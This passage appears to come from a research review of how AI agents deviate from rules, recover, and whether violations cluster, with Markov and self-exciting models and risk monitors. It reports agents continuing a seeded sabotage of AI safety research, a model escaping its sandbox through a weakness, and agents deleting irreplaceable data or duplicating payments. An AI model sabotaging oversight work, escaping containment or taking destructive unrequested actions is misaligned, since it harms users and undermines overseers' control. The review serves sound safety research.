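To recover on purpose, an agent has to notice that something is wrong and then correct it. Researchers have measured these steps separately, though again for errors rather than rule violations.

Agents notice errors mainly when there is a visible failure or an explicit error message. Rahman and colleagues used language models to judge from agents' visible reasoning whether the agents ever acknowledged their first mistake. In 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agents never acknowledged it, and without a visible failure they caught it in only about one run in seven. Wang and colleagues cite Kraishan's experiment *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, in which agents received faulty tool results. The agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but plausible value.

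If a safeguard blocks a forbidden call, the agent receives an explicit refusal. If the call succeeds, the agent gets the result it requested and no error message, so the breach probably resembles a quiet fault. An agent may also knowingly break a rule, in which case better error detection would not help.

Noticing an error doesn't help much if the agent can't repair it. In the desktop experiment, agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs when they recognised the error they had inherited and in 12.2% when they did not. Noticing may not have caused even this small gap, since errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix. Hu and colleagues observed that agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or corrected only some of the consequences.

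Training can improve both. The same researchers fine-tuned the weak Qwen model on 8,577 runs in which an agent had made a real mistake and later completed the task. The model then recognised 35.2% of inherited errors, up from 19.9%. Training on a similar amount of text from runs that simply succeeded raised the share only to 23.6%, so seeing recoveries helped more than extra practice on the tasks. When the model resumed right after the error, its completion rate rose from 1.2% to 4.7%, but when it resumed 20 or more steps later, it still completed no tasks.

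In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can restore an earlier state of the computer. They selected successful runs whose actions completed the task again on every replay. They stopped each run partway through, led it off course with unsuitable actions, and gave the agent a limited number of steps to recover. They then replayed the rest of the original run and counted the recovery only if the screen had matched the earlier state and the replay completed the task. The replay can detect hidden damage that a screenshot would miss, such as a changed settings file.

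Agents that continued with their task rarely restored the earlier state. When the researchers described that state and told them to return to it, they succeeded more than ten times as often. The comparison probably exaggerates how poorly agents recover on their own, because an agent can fix a problem and finish the task by another route without returning to the earlier state. Still, it shows that agents have recovery skills they don't use unless prompted, so a monitor that reports what went wrong and what to restore could raise r without retraining. The monitor's instructions also have to be correct, since Bang and colleagues found that poor recovery attempts could push a run further off course.

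### Why failed runs can't provide the recovery probability

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. In 19 of these runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. In one, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), but no response completely removed the underlying fault.

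For each run, the annotating language model recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so it could not have recorded a fault that an agent had fully repaired. We therefore can't conclude from these records that r is close to zero. In most of the 11 cases where the model placed the origin of the failure later than human annotators had placed the decisive mistake, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake before a different one caused the failure.

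Recording every fault in the failed runs would still give a biased answer, because agents that recover are more likely to finish their task and drop out of the sample. In the earlier example, where a compliant agent completes its task with probability 0.02 per step, the chain implies that 20% of runs fail. In those runs alone, deviant agents return to compliance with probability 0.15 per step instead of 0.25 and break down with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05, while compliant agents deviate with probability 0.05 instead of 0.03. Putting the values from the failed runs into the formula gives a mean time to failure of 47 steps instead of 220.

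Letting agents try again from failed runs, as Hu and colleagues did, removes only part of the bias. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with an 80% chance of recovery on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Agents then recover from 45% of errors on the first attempt. The failed runs contain mostly hard errors, so on a second attempt agents recover from only 23% of the errors in those runs. The experiment measures recovery from errors that agents have already failed to recover from once, so it is useful for comparing agents but underestimates r.

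To estimate r, a researcher has to follow every deviation in a representative set of runs, whether or not the runs succeed, and divide the number of returns by the number of deviant steps. Deviant steps count even if the run ends before the agent returns. None of these studies provides an estimate of r for violations.

### Stopping a breach and undoing its effects

When an agent stops breaking a rule, its behaviour has recovered, but effects such as a sent message remain. Restoring the agent to an earlier point in its run doesn't undo these effects and may repeat them. Wang and colleagues cite work on five agent frameworks in which a restored agent could make the same payment twice. In *LIMBO*, another test they cite, leading models duplicated a write in 56–74% of episodes when the original request was still in progress or arrived again. Labelling each write so that the receiving service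 could recognise a repeat cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Such a safeguard lowers b, which in the chain helps at least as much as a similar improvement in r.

Their own 95 runs can't show how well agents undo external effects, because in 92 of them the agent never touched a shared or outside system. Rahman and colleagues, however, identified 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and judged 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and then solved its task, so the run was a success by its final outcome despite the loss. Such actions are unsafe but don't necessarily break a stated rule.

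A model can distinguish the two kinds of recovery by tracking the agent's conduct and its lasting effects separately. Suppose a compliant agent deviates with probability 0.03 per step. At each step, a deviant agent returns to compliance with probability 0.25, and with probability 0.02 it leaves a lasting external effect and stays deviant. An observer who checks only conduct would find about 11% of agents deviant at both step 100 and step 1,000, and might conclude that the risk had stabilised. But the share of runs with at least one lasting effect would rise from 18% to 87% between those steps.

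## Does an earlier deviation itself raise the risk of later ones in AI agents?

Differences between runs can look like state dependence. For example, if half of all runs have a 9% chance of a violation at every step and the other half have a 1% chance, the overall chance of a violation at the next step is 8.2% after a violation and 4.8% after a clean step, even though no violation influences any other.

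Such a mix can imitate the jump and decay of a self-exciting process. A run that has been clean for 20 steps probably belongs to the safer half, and its estimated chance of a violation at the next step is 2.3%. If it then has a violation, the estimate jumps to 6.0%, and after another 20 clean steps it falls to 2.9%. A Hawkes model fitted to these runs would have a positive kernel and would predict new runs better than a single constant rate for all runs, although no run's own rate changed.

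The mix and the fading kernel differ in how the violation rate changes in the steps after a violation. In the mix, the rate is 8.2% at every later step, from the first to the fiftieth, averaged over whatever happens in between. With a fading kernel, it declines towards the overall rate. But a hidden deviant state produces the same decline, and so does a task with an easy part and a hard part. A decline therefore shows that something changes during runs, but it doesn't show that violations cause the change.

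### How much depends on the task

Differences between tasks can be very large in agent data. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined programs that predict from the start of a run whether the agent will fail at the task. These programs do not predict individual errors or rule violations. The usual score for them is AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk estimate than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

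In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself, and gives every run its task's failure rate, scores 0.9 across all twenty runs. Among runs of the same task, it scores 0.5 because they all get the same estimate.

The same contrast appeared in 80,036 coding runs. A predictor given only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945. Predictors given the first five turns of a run scored 0.686 overall, but only 0.543 on comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model. The latter score rose to 0.653 after twenty turns, though fewer than half of the runs lasted that long. In another collection of 67,074 runs, it stayed at about 0.5 throughout the first twenty turns.

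If early deviations strongly raised the risk of failure, runs that started badly should have been easier to identify. This evidence is indirect because the predictors used features such as message length, repetition and error messages, none of which measures deviation itself. Accumulating deviations could explain the later rise in the first collection, but so could failing runs becoming easier to recognise.

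### Off-path tool calls that follow one another

Comparing steps within a run removes any difference between runs that lasts for the whole run, such as a rate of 1% in one and 9% in another. *Capable but Unreliable* makes this comparison for tool calls that leave the usual solution path. A call counts as off-path if at most half of the successful runs on the task used that tool. Such a call may be neither an error nor a violation, since an unusual tool can still complete the task.

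The 22.7-point increase after an off-path call comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, with a baseline rate of 18.1%. All the pairs come from tasks that the same model solved in some of its three attempts and failed in others. The estimate uses a separate average rate for each run, so fixed differences in risk between runs cannot explain the increase. In short runs, this adjustment lowers the estimate. For example, if two of a run's twenty calls are off-path, its average rate is 10%, but after setting aside the first off-path call, only one of the other nineteen is off-path, or about 5%.

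The adjustment does not remove differences between parts of a run. Suppose a run has 40 calls. Each of the ten calls in a subtask in the middle has a 50% chance of being off-path, and each of the other thirty has a 7% chance. About 18% of all calls are then off-path. The chance is 35% right after an off-path call and 14% otherwise, a gap of 21 points even though no call affects another.

Repeated use of one tool adds to the gap. An agent that chooses an unusual search tool and sends it five queries has made one choice, but it adds four pairs of consecutive off-path calls to the data. The paper also reports that agents retry the failed tool after about 47% of errors.

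The paper's causal claim relies on the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. The paper argues that, because the model and the task are the same in all three attempts, only chance decides which attempt leaves the path. But the environment can also vary by chance. If a web page fails to load in one attempt, several later calls may be off-path for that reason alone.

Another test compared runs that left the usual path early with runs that left it late. The early group already followed the path less closely before its first off-path call, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of that call. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, which counts how many of the usual tools a run has used so far. A run that leaves the path at its second call has made only one call before then.

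The paper concedes that an unobserved cause could make a run both leave the path and fail. It proposes copying a run three quarters of the way through, letting one copy continue, and steering the other back to the usual tools. To find out whether one off-path call leads to another, researchers should make the copies differ in a single call and compare the calls that follow. Until someone does this, the 22.7 points measure only how strongly off-path calls cluster within runs.

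### Inserting errors into a model's record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did change the history its models saw. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The experiment concerns errors in that total rather than rule violations.

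All but the smallest models were almost always right at the first turn, but the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy at individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next turn wrong.

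The decline could have come from the length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but they also got worse as errors were added. Because the researchers set the share of errors themselves, this further drop cannot be explained by weaker runs having more errors.

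The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to succeed at tasks makes them less inclined to continue patterns in the context. The models also no longer had their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer to their old answers when reasoning about a new turn. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

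Most leading agents now reason before they act, so they may be less affected. But a model can compute the running sum without relying on its earlier answers, because every word it needs is still in the context, whereas an agent that edits files or sends messages has to build on what it has already done. The paper reports the same effect in agents doing simulated household tasks, web shopping and research questions.

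The experiment varied the share of wrong answers in the whole record, not their position, so it does not show how quickly the influence of one error fades. It therefore does not provide a kernel for a self-exciting model.

### Starting a model in the middle of a bad run

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses a similar method to test whether a model continues harmful conduct. In each of its 100 scenarios, the model reads a history of three harmful steps and then chooses between two harmful actions and two safe ones, such as reporting the problem. Some of the harmful steps break stated rules, but the scoring is based on harm.

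With a neutral instruction, the 17 models chose a harmful action in 0% to 76% of the scenarios, and six never did. These rates do not measure the effect of the history, because no model received the neutral instruction with a harmless history. The 76% rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

He varied the number of harmful steps only under a second instruction, which asked the model to act consistently with the history. When all three earlier steps were safe, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. When all three were harmful, 11 of the 17 models chose a harmful action at least 95% of the time. Some models switched after one harmful step and others only after two. The history clearly affected the models' choices, but the instruction had asked them to be consistent with it, and they had their reasoning switched off where possible.

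In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models research work of the kind done inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the work unprompted. The researchers also placed the models in runs where the earlier reasoning and actions were the start of a sabotage attempt. The British government's AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%.

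The difference between zero and 7% suggests state dependence, but the history contained reasoning that gave a motive for sabotage, as well as the first act. A model may have continued the plan in that reasoning, and might have done so even without the first act. Giving some models the same reasoning without the act would separate the two effects.

Placing models in the run also removes the selection that occurs in ordinary use, where the runs that contain sabotage would be those most inclined to it and might continue it far more often than 7% of the time. The test measures the effect of a bad history on a typical run, which is what we need to establish state dependence. It does not measure how a run that went wrong by itself would continue, so 93% is not an estimate of the recovery probability.

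### When a permitted action leads to a violation

The most detailed evidence on rule violations concerns those triggered by correct precedents rather than by earlier violations. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. The small model, which they call the guard, works through a queue of ten items and can act on each item, skip it or ask the user.

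In one version, the requests are to delete old files. The seventh file is under an active legal hold, so deleting it is a violation. The third file is either an ordinary file or one that was under a legal hold until the legal department lifted it. The guard may delete it in both cases, and the queues are otherwise identical. Two other versions use refunds that need a manager's approval and software packages that may still be in use. The table shows how often six of the 13 models acted on the restricted seventh item.

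| Model | Third item ordinary | Third item's restriction lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |

The rate rose in all 13 models, though the paper reports each model's result at the sampling settings where the effect was largest. At the settings common to all models, Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations in either queue.

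The prompt in these tasks did not state the rule, so the guard had to infer it from the markings on the item. Tian and colleagues also ran a customer-service test with an explicit rule against lifting a phone line's suspension after the contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 62% of episodes after it had lifted a permitted suspension, and in 5% after it had made a different kind of permitted change. The rise was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.3% to 2.5%. The models had reasoning switched on in this test, so reasoning does not always protect against a misleading history.

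The lifted restriction is new information that might itself mislead the guard, whatever the guard does with the item. To test this, the researchers took runs in which the guard had acted on the third item and changed only that decision to a skip, leaving the item and the notice that lifted its restriction in the record. The guard then skipped the restricted item more often. When they changed the decision to a question to the user, the guard asked more often. Both effects appeared in all seven models in the main test. Changing the decision on an ordinary item to a skip had only about a fifth of the effect.

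In another test, the researchers took runs that had ended in a violation and deleted the third item and the guard's response. Compared with deleting an ordinary item, this reduced the probability of the violation by 92% for Qwen3.5-4B and 96% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 29% for Nemotron-Cascade-2. The smaller reduction for Nemotron-Cascade-2 is plausible because that model often acted on the restricted item even without a precedent. Because the test used only runs that ended in violations, it shows what those violations depended on but doesn't measure how common they are.

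The guards mostly broke the rule unknowingly. When Tian and colleagues asked models for a verdict before each action, most of the models judged the restricted item to be allowed. One guard wrote in its closing summary that a restricted file had received the release, though only the earlier file had. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. The earlier decision thus changed how the guard read the next case, and there is no sign that it made the guard more willing to defy rules.

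### What this means for self-exciting models

In a self-exciting model, only violations raise the intensity. Deleting a file whose hold has been lifted is not a violation, so the model gives the restricted item the same risk in both queues. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, the actual risks are 0.5% and 23.4%. An analyst who pooled the two queues and fitted such a model would estimate a 12% baseline risk at the restricted item and no excitation, because no queue contains an earlier violation.

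Permitted actions can also raise the first-violation curve, which excitation between violations does not affect. Tian and colleagues calculate that Qwen3.5-9B has a 5% chance of acting on at least one of ten different restricted items without a precedent and a 93% chance with one. An audit searching the record for the first faulty step would find only the violation, because the precedent was permitted.

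The obvious fix is a multivariate model in which permitted actions are a second type of event that can raise the rate of violations. Its kernel would have to depend on how similar the permitted action is to the restricted one. In the refund task, Nemotron-3.5 approved a restricted refund of $2,400 in 10% of episodes after a permitted refund of $210 and in 58% after one of $2,150.

Even then, a sum of fading contributions fits the data poorly. Nemotron-3.5 acted on the restricted item in 6% of episodes without a precedent, 54% with one precedent immediately before the item, 63% with four precedents, and 59% with one precedent eight items earlier. In a linear model, four precedents should add much more than one, and at a decay rate of 0.2 per step, moving a precedent from one item back to eight should cut its contribution by three quarters. Each rate comes from only 96 episodes, but the results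 seem to fit a Markov chain better, with one precedent moving the agent into a riskier state where it stays.

Risk also differs widely between items, so the experiment contains heterogeneity as well as state dependence. After a precedent, Qwen3.5-4B acts on about 30% of restricted items. If every item carried that risk, asking for one item in ten separate sessions would succeed at least once in 97% of cases. Tian and colleagues measured 45%. The rate is lower because the model releases some items readily and others almost never.

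The study does not measure whether one violation leads to others, because each queue has only one restricted item. The same mechanism could produce this effect, since a guard's decision to delete a file under an active hold also enters its record and may serve as a precedent for the next file. This would be self-excitation in the strict sense, and adding a second restricted item to the queue would be enough to test for it.

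### When the environment carries the risk

All the experiments so far changed the text that a model reads, but a past action can also raise later risk by changing the outside world. The workshop paper *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent's actions can move the system it works on into a risky state, in which the agent is more likely to take risky actions. It models this as a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose transitions also depend on the agent's choices. The effect occurred in an experiment modelled on traffic monitoring. The risky actions in the paper need not be errors or rule violations.

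An earlier deviation can raise the risk of later ones even if the agent has no memory of it. In an invented example, an agent takes a risky action with probability 2% per step when the system is in its normal state and 10% when it is in a risky state. A risky action puts a normal system into the risky state, and the system returns to normal with probability 5% per step. In the long run, the system is in the risky state 29% of the time, and the agent takes risky actions on 4.3% of steps, more than twice the rate in the normal state. Wiping the agent's context after every step or replacing the agent with a fresh copy would not lower these rates.

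### Separating the record from the world

To find out which kind of memory is at work, a researcher could stop a run immediately after a violation and make four copies of it. The first copy stays as it is. In the second, the researcher deletes the violation from the context but leaves its effects in the environment. In the third, the record stays and the researcher undoes the effects. In the fourth, both are gone. Each copy then continues many times, and the researcher counts how often another violation follows within, say, twenty steps. The results might look like this:

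| | Effects left in place | Effects undone |
|---|---|---|
| Violation still in the context | 14% | 5% |
| Violation deleted from the context | 9% | 2% |

In this invented example, the record alone adds 3 points to the risk and the changed environment alone adds 7. Together they add 12, slightly more than the sum. If the record caused the whole increase, the two figures in each row would be equal. Heterogeneity can't explain the differences, because all four copies come from the same run.

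Several details could spoil the comparison. Deleting a turn also shortens the context, so the researcher should delete an ordinary turn from another set of copies, as Tian and colleagues did. Any later steps the agent has already written may mention the violation and need editing too. An agent without a record of the violation may also discover its effects, for instance by opening a settings page, which puts the information back in the record. Comparing the copies over the first few steps would limit this problem. Undoing the effects while keeping the record can confuse the agent, because it would remember a change that no longer exists.

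OpenAI's speedrun case shows why both comparisons are needed. If someone had deleted the escape from the model's context but left the weakness in the sandbox, the model would have had to find it again. Repairing only the sandbox would have left evidence in the context that looking for weaknesses had worked.

Wang and colleagues asked a related question about errors. The annotating language model labeled 35 of their 95 failed runs as ones where restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the fault would have been enough. It labeled another 56 as having a fault in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. If those labels are correct, the risk in the 56 runs came from how the agent approached the task, and no earlier deviation was needed to explain it. However, nobody has tested the labels by restoring and repeating the runs.

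Almost all the experimental evidence so far concerns the record of earlier actions in the agent's context. In the running-sum task, a wrong answer changes nothing outside the conversation, and in the cleanup task, deleting one file doesn't change the next. Changes to the record are also easier to reverse. Tian and colleagues had the same model judge each proposed action again in a fresh context. This removed the effect of the precedent in six of seven models, although the models acting as judges asked the user more often. If the effects of a violation remain in the environment, clearing the context can make matters worse, because an agent with no record of having changed a permission has no reason to change it back.

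## How well do these models fit recorded agent runs?

Few studies have fitted either type of model to AI agent runs. A good fit can mean that a model predicts the agent's next state, reproduces how long runs take, or predicts later errors better than a simpler model. None of these results shows by itself that one violation causes another. Most of the events in the data are also not violations.

### Five levels of risk

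In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a Markov chain to 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules convert these three facts into a risk level. For example, reading a sensitive file puts the agent at "mild" and reading credentials at "elevated". The agent reaches "violated" once it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

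The chain's transition probabilities come from 2,375 steps in 285 training runs:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The 95% interval for the probability of jumping from mild to violated is 11% to 16%. This assumes every transition is independent, but the agent repeated each task five to ten times, so the true uncertainty is larger.

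The results differ enormously between types of task. For each type, the researchers fitted a separate chain and calculated the chance of reaching "violated" within five steps:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
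| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any level |

In this study, an agent can commit a violation without breaking a stated rule. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to share a summary of customer feedback with the team, and the agent's email includes raw customer data. The labelling method detects that the agent read private data and then sent an email, but not what the email contained, so an agent that removed the private details would get the same label. The labelling rules also ignore the order of events. An agent that fetched a web page, then read a customer file, then made an irreversible change to its own files would count as having violated, although it sent nothing. The 85.1% may therefore largely reflect how often communication tasks require an agent to read private data and send a message.

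### Why violation is certain in the long run

According to Dhodapkar and Pishori, every agent in their model eventually reaches "violated" if nobody intervenes. This follows from how they defined the states. They record data exposure and tool use at their highest values so far, so neither can fall, and the fitted chain contains no move to a lower risk level. The agent has some chance of moving up from every level except "violated", which it cannot leave.

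In the critical state, for example, the agent has a 7% chance of violating a rule at each step and otherwise stays there. The chance that it has not violated a rule after k steps is 0.93^k, which is 48% after ten steps and 3% after fifty.

The result also depends on the model having no state for completed tasks. If a critical agent finished its task with probability 7% per step, as often as it violated, only half of such runs would end in a violation. In the recorded data, 151 of the 157 technical runs ended without a violation. According to the paper itself, the probability that matters in practice is that of a violation within the expected length of a task.

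The runs don't show that agents can't recover, because the chain's definition rules out downward moves. The chain also treats all runs the same once they reach a first violation, so it can't show whether one violation leads to another.

### Why "mild" looks riskier than "critical"

Across all tasks combined, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from the mild level but only 29.5% from the critical level. Within each type of task, higher levels reportedly carry more risk, as expected.

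The reversal occurs because the two levels contain different mixtures of tasks. Mild steps come disproportionately from communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, whereas critical steps are spread across all four types. Suppose the five-step risk in communication tasks is 85% after a mild step and 95% after a critical one, and in technical tasks it is 2% and 4%. If communication tasks account for half of mild steps but only 30% of critical steps, and technical tasks account for the rest, the pooled risks are 44% after a mild step and 31% after a critical one, so critical steps look safer overall even though they are riskier in both types of task.

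An operator who used the pooled chain would therefore intervene at the wrong moments. The pooled figure for mild is also wrong for almost every task, far too low for communication and far too high for debugging.

### How much of the past matters

To test whether the current risk level is enough to predict the next one, Dhodapkar and Pishori compared chains that used the last one, two or three levels:

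| Levels used | Next level predicted correctly | Average log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| Two | 81.6% | −0.546 |
| Three | 83.6% | −0.494 |

A statistical test also rejected the first-order assumption (p < 0.001). The researchers kept the first-order chain because it is fast and they considered the improvement from dropping the assumption modest.

In every row of the pooled matrix, the most likely next level is the current one, so the first-order chain always predicts no change. Its 75.3% accuracy is therefore the share of steps at which the level stayed the same, and does not measure whether the chain can predict a rise.

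The log likelihood is more informative because it scores the whole predicted distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat means the model assigned the outcome e ≈ 2.7 times as much probability. Predicting from the last two levels instead of only the last one gains 0.085 nats. If that is an average per transition, as the size of the scores suggests, the gain over 2,375 transitions is about 200 nats. The Akaike criterion subtracts one nat for each additional parameter, and the second-order chain has at most 80 more parameters than the first-order chain, so the criterion would clearly favour the second-order chain.

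This extra memory could come from differences between tasks rather than from an agent's past affecting its future. The paper gives one figure per chain for all tasks together, and an agent that has just moved from safe to mild is probably doing a different kind of task from one that has been at mild for several steps. The previous level can therefore improve the prediction by indicating the type of task. Repeating the comparison within each type would show how much memory remains.

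### What the type of task predicts by itself

Dhodapkar and Pishori also used their chains as a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk crosses a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs with a violation and 4 of the 34 without one. On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model judging each step separately flagged 20 of the runs with a violation and 13 of those without one.

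Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any steps, would work about as well as the monitor. In the full dataset, this rule would catch 180 of the 186 runs with a violation (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 others (12%). The monitor caught 95% and wrongly flagged 12%. The paper compares the monitor with keyword matching and language-model judges, but not with the type of task alone, so the monitor's success isn't evidence that the chain describes how risk develops during a run. Similarly, for coding agents, a predictor based only on how often each task failed scored far better than predictors based on the start of the run.

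A second-order version of the monitor produced exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first-order one. This suggests that detection depended mainly on the type of task rather than on the details of the path.

In 19 runs of Claude Haiku, the chance of jumping from the mild state to the violated state was 11.6% per step, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. The sample is too small to rule out a difference between the models, but the tasks and available tools probably explain much of the pattern.

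### A success-or-failure chain tested on simulated runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a stricter procedure for deciding whether a chain fits, but applies it only to simulated data. Under this procedure, an analyst uses a chain to predict reliability only if it passes both the Akaike criterion and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success.

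The paper's main test used simulated runs, 400 from each of seven absorbing chains modelled on MAST, a public catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. For each set, the paper fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the share of the other half that would have succeeded by each step. The predicted and observed shares differed by at most 5.3 percentage points across the seven sets, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject any of the chains.

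These results show that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when one generated the data, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show that agents behave like Markov chains. The public MAST data lack the step-by-step features that the procedure needs, and the paper leaves recorded runs from coding and customer-service benchmarks to future work.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only successful runs, so a chain can pass it while getting the timing of failures wrong. This gap matters when failures are irreversible. For a safety application, the same test should be run on the times to failure.

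Rare failures are also hard to estimate because the procedure adds one to every transition count so that no possible transition gets a probability of zero. Suppose there are six intermediate states and two endings, and agents visit one intermediate state 20 times without ever failing there. The estimated chance of failure from that state is then 1/(20 + 8), or about 3.6% per step, entirely because of the added count. Over a run of several hundred steps, this could account for most of the predicted risk.

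Even without this problem, the estimates can be imprecise. In one of the paper's illustrative chains, the chance of moving directly from a tool call to success is 6.4% per step, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 9.4%. If we knew only that the breakdown probability b was in that range, but knew q = 0.03 and r = 0.25 exactly, the mean time to irreversible failure could be anywhere from about 130 to 270 steps.

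The paper also derives a limit for agents that rarely fail. Take a chain with one intermediate state, from which the agent succeeds with probability 0.02 and fails with probability 0.0002 at each step. Its chance of having succeeded by step 50 is 63.3%. As failure becomes ever rarer relative to success, and success itself takes many steps, this curve approaches

1 − exp(−0.02 × 50) = 63.2%.

The limiting formula has the same form as the Goel–Okumoto model, which software engineers use to describe how the number of bugs found in testing grows towards a ceiling. But if the agent fails as often as it succeeds, its true chance of success by step 50 is 43.5%, and the limiting formula is badly wrong. It describes how quickly reliable agents finish, and can't predict the irreversible-failure curve because failures drop out in the limit.

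### Other chains learned from agent runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, learned Markov chains from simulated driving and household tasks and used them in a monitor that predicts whether an agent will remain safe. Some of the events they modelled break actual rules, such as failing to stop at a red light, but the driving system was not a language model. They used only 30 runs per driving scenario, well below the number needed to guarantee the chain's accuracy. In the driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. The household agent did use a language model, and adding warnings to its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. These tests show that a chain can be useful for timely intervention, but not whether the next state depends only on the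 current one, as the chain assumes.

Newer work covers more data but different events. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines with 7 to 43 states from twelve public datasets. Each state is the agent's most recent kind of action. On one customer-service benchmark, a single machine built from the runs of four language models could reproduce every sequence of actions from each of them. This shows that the machine allows every transition that occurred, but not that its transition probabilities are correct.

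Cho and colleagues also used features of the states to predict task failure, with AUROC scores of up to 0.94 on held-out runs. These failures are not rule violations, and a high score across many tasks can again result from differences in task difficulty. Among self-exciting models, *HawkesLLM* (2026) fits a Hawkes process to the times at which parts of a text simulation become active, rather than to errors or violations.

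### Self-exciting errors in coding sessions

Yan and colleagues fitted self-exciting models to two sets of recorded errors. They mainly tested whether including earlier errors improves prediction when the model already accounts for context, such as which language model is running. For each dataset, they fitted the same baseline with and without the error history.

The AgentLogs dataset contains sessions of coding agents on GitHub. The researchers kept 163 sessions from five software projects and found 50 action errors, such as invalid commands, and 111 state errors, such as false claims about a file. They excluded sessions where they could not settle whether an action or claim was an error. In the model, the baseline error rate varies with the project, the language model and the time since the session began. Past errors affect the rate through four exponential terms with time constants between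 0.8 and 3.2 minutes.

The models were fitted to 85 sessions with 109 errors and tested on 78 later sessions with 52 errors. The timing score rises when a model predicts a high error rate at the times errors occur, and falls as the total number of errors it predicts over the session grows. Including history improved this score by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which means the history model gave the observed timing about 23,000 times as much probability as the model without history. But the average gain per error was only 0.19 nats, or a factor of 1.2. Using history to predict the type of each error added another 5.2 nats.

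There is little evidence of one error following another. Of the 78 test sessions, 49 had no errors, 21 had one, and only eight had several. Those eight sessions contain all 23 errors that followed an earlier one. The history part of the model has 16 weights for each project, or 80 in total, and the researchers estimated them from 109 errors. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting but can't make up for having so few errors.

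The result also depended on how the data were split. In an earlier split, with 26 test sessions and 20 errors, the timing gain was 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. Yan and colleagues chose the larger test set after seeing these results and call the analysis exploratory. Their intervals don't include the uncertainty from trying several models and splits, or from mistakes in labelling the errors. The timing gain was positive in four of the five projects and slightly negative in the fifth.

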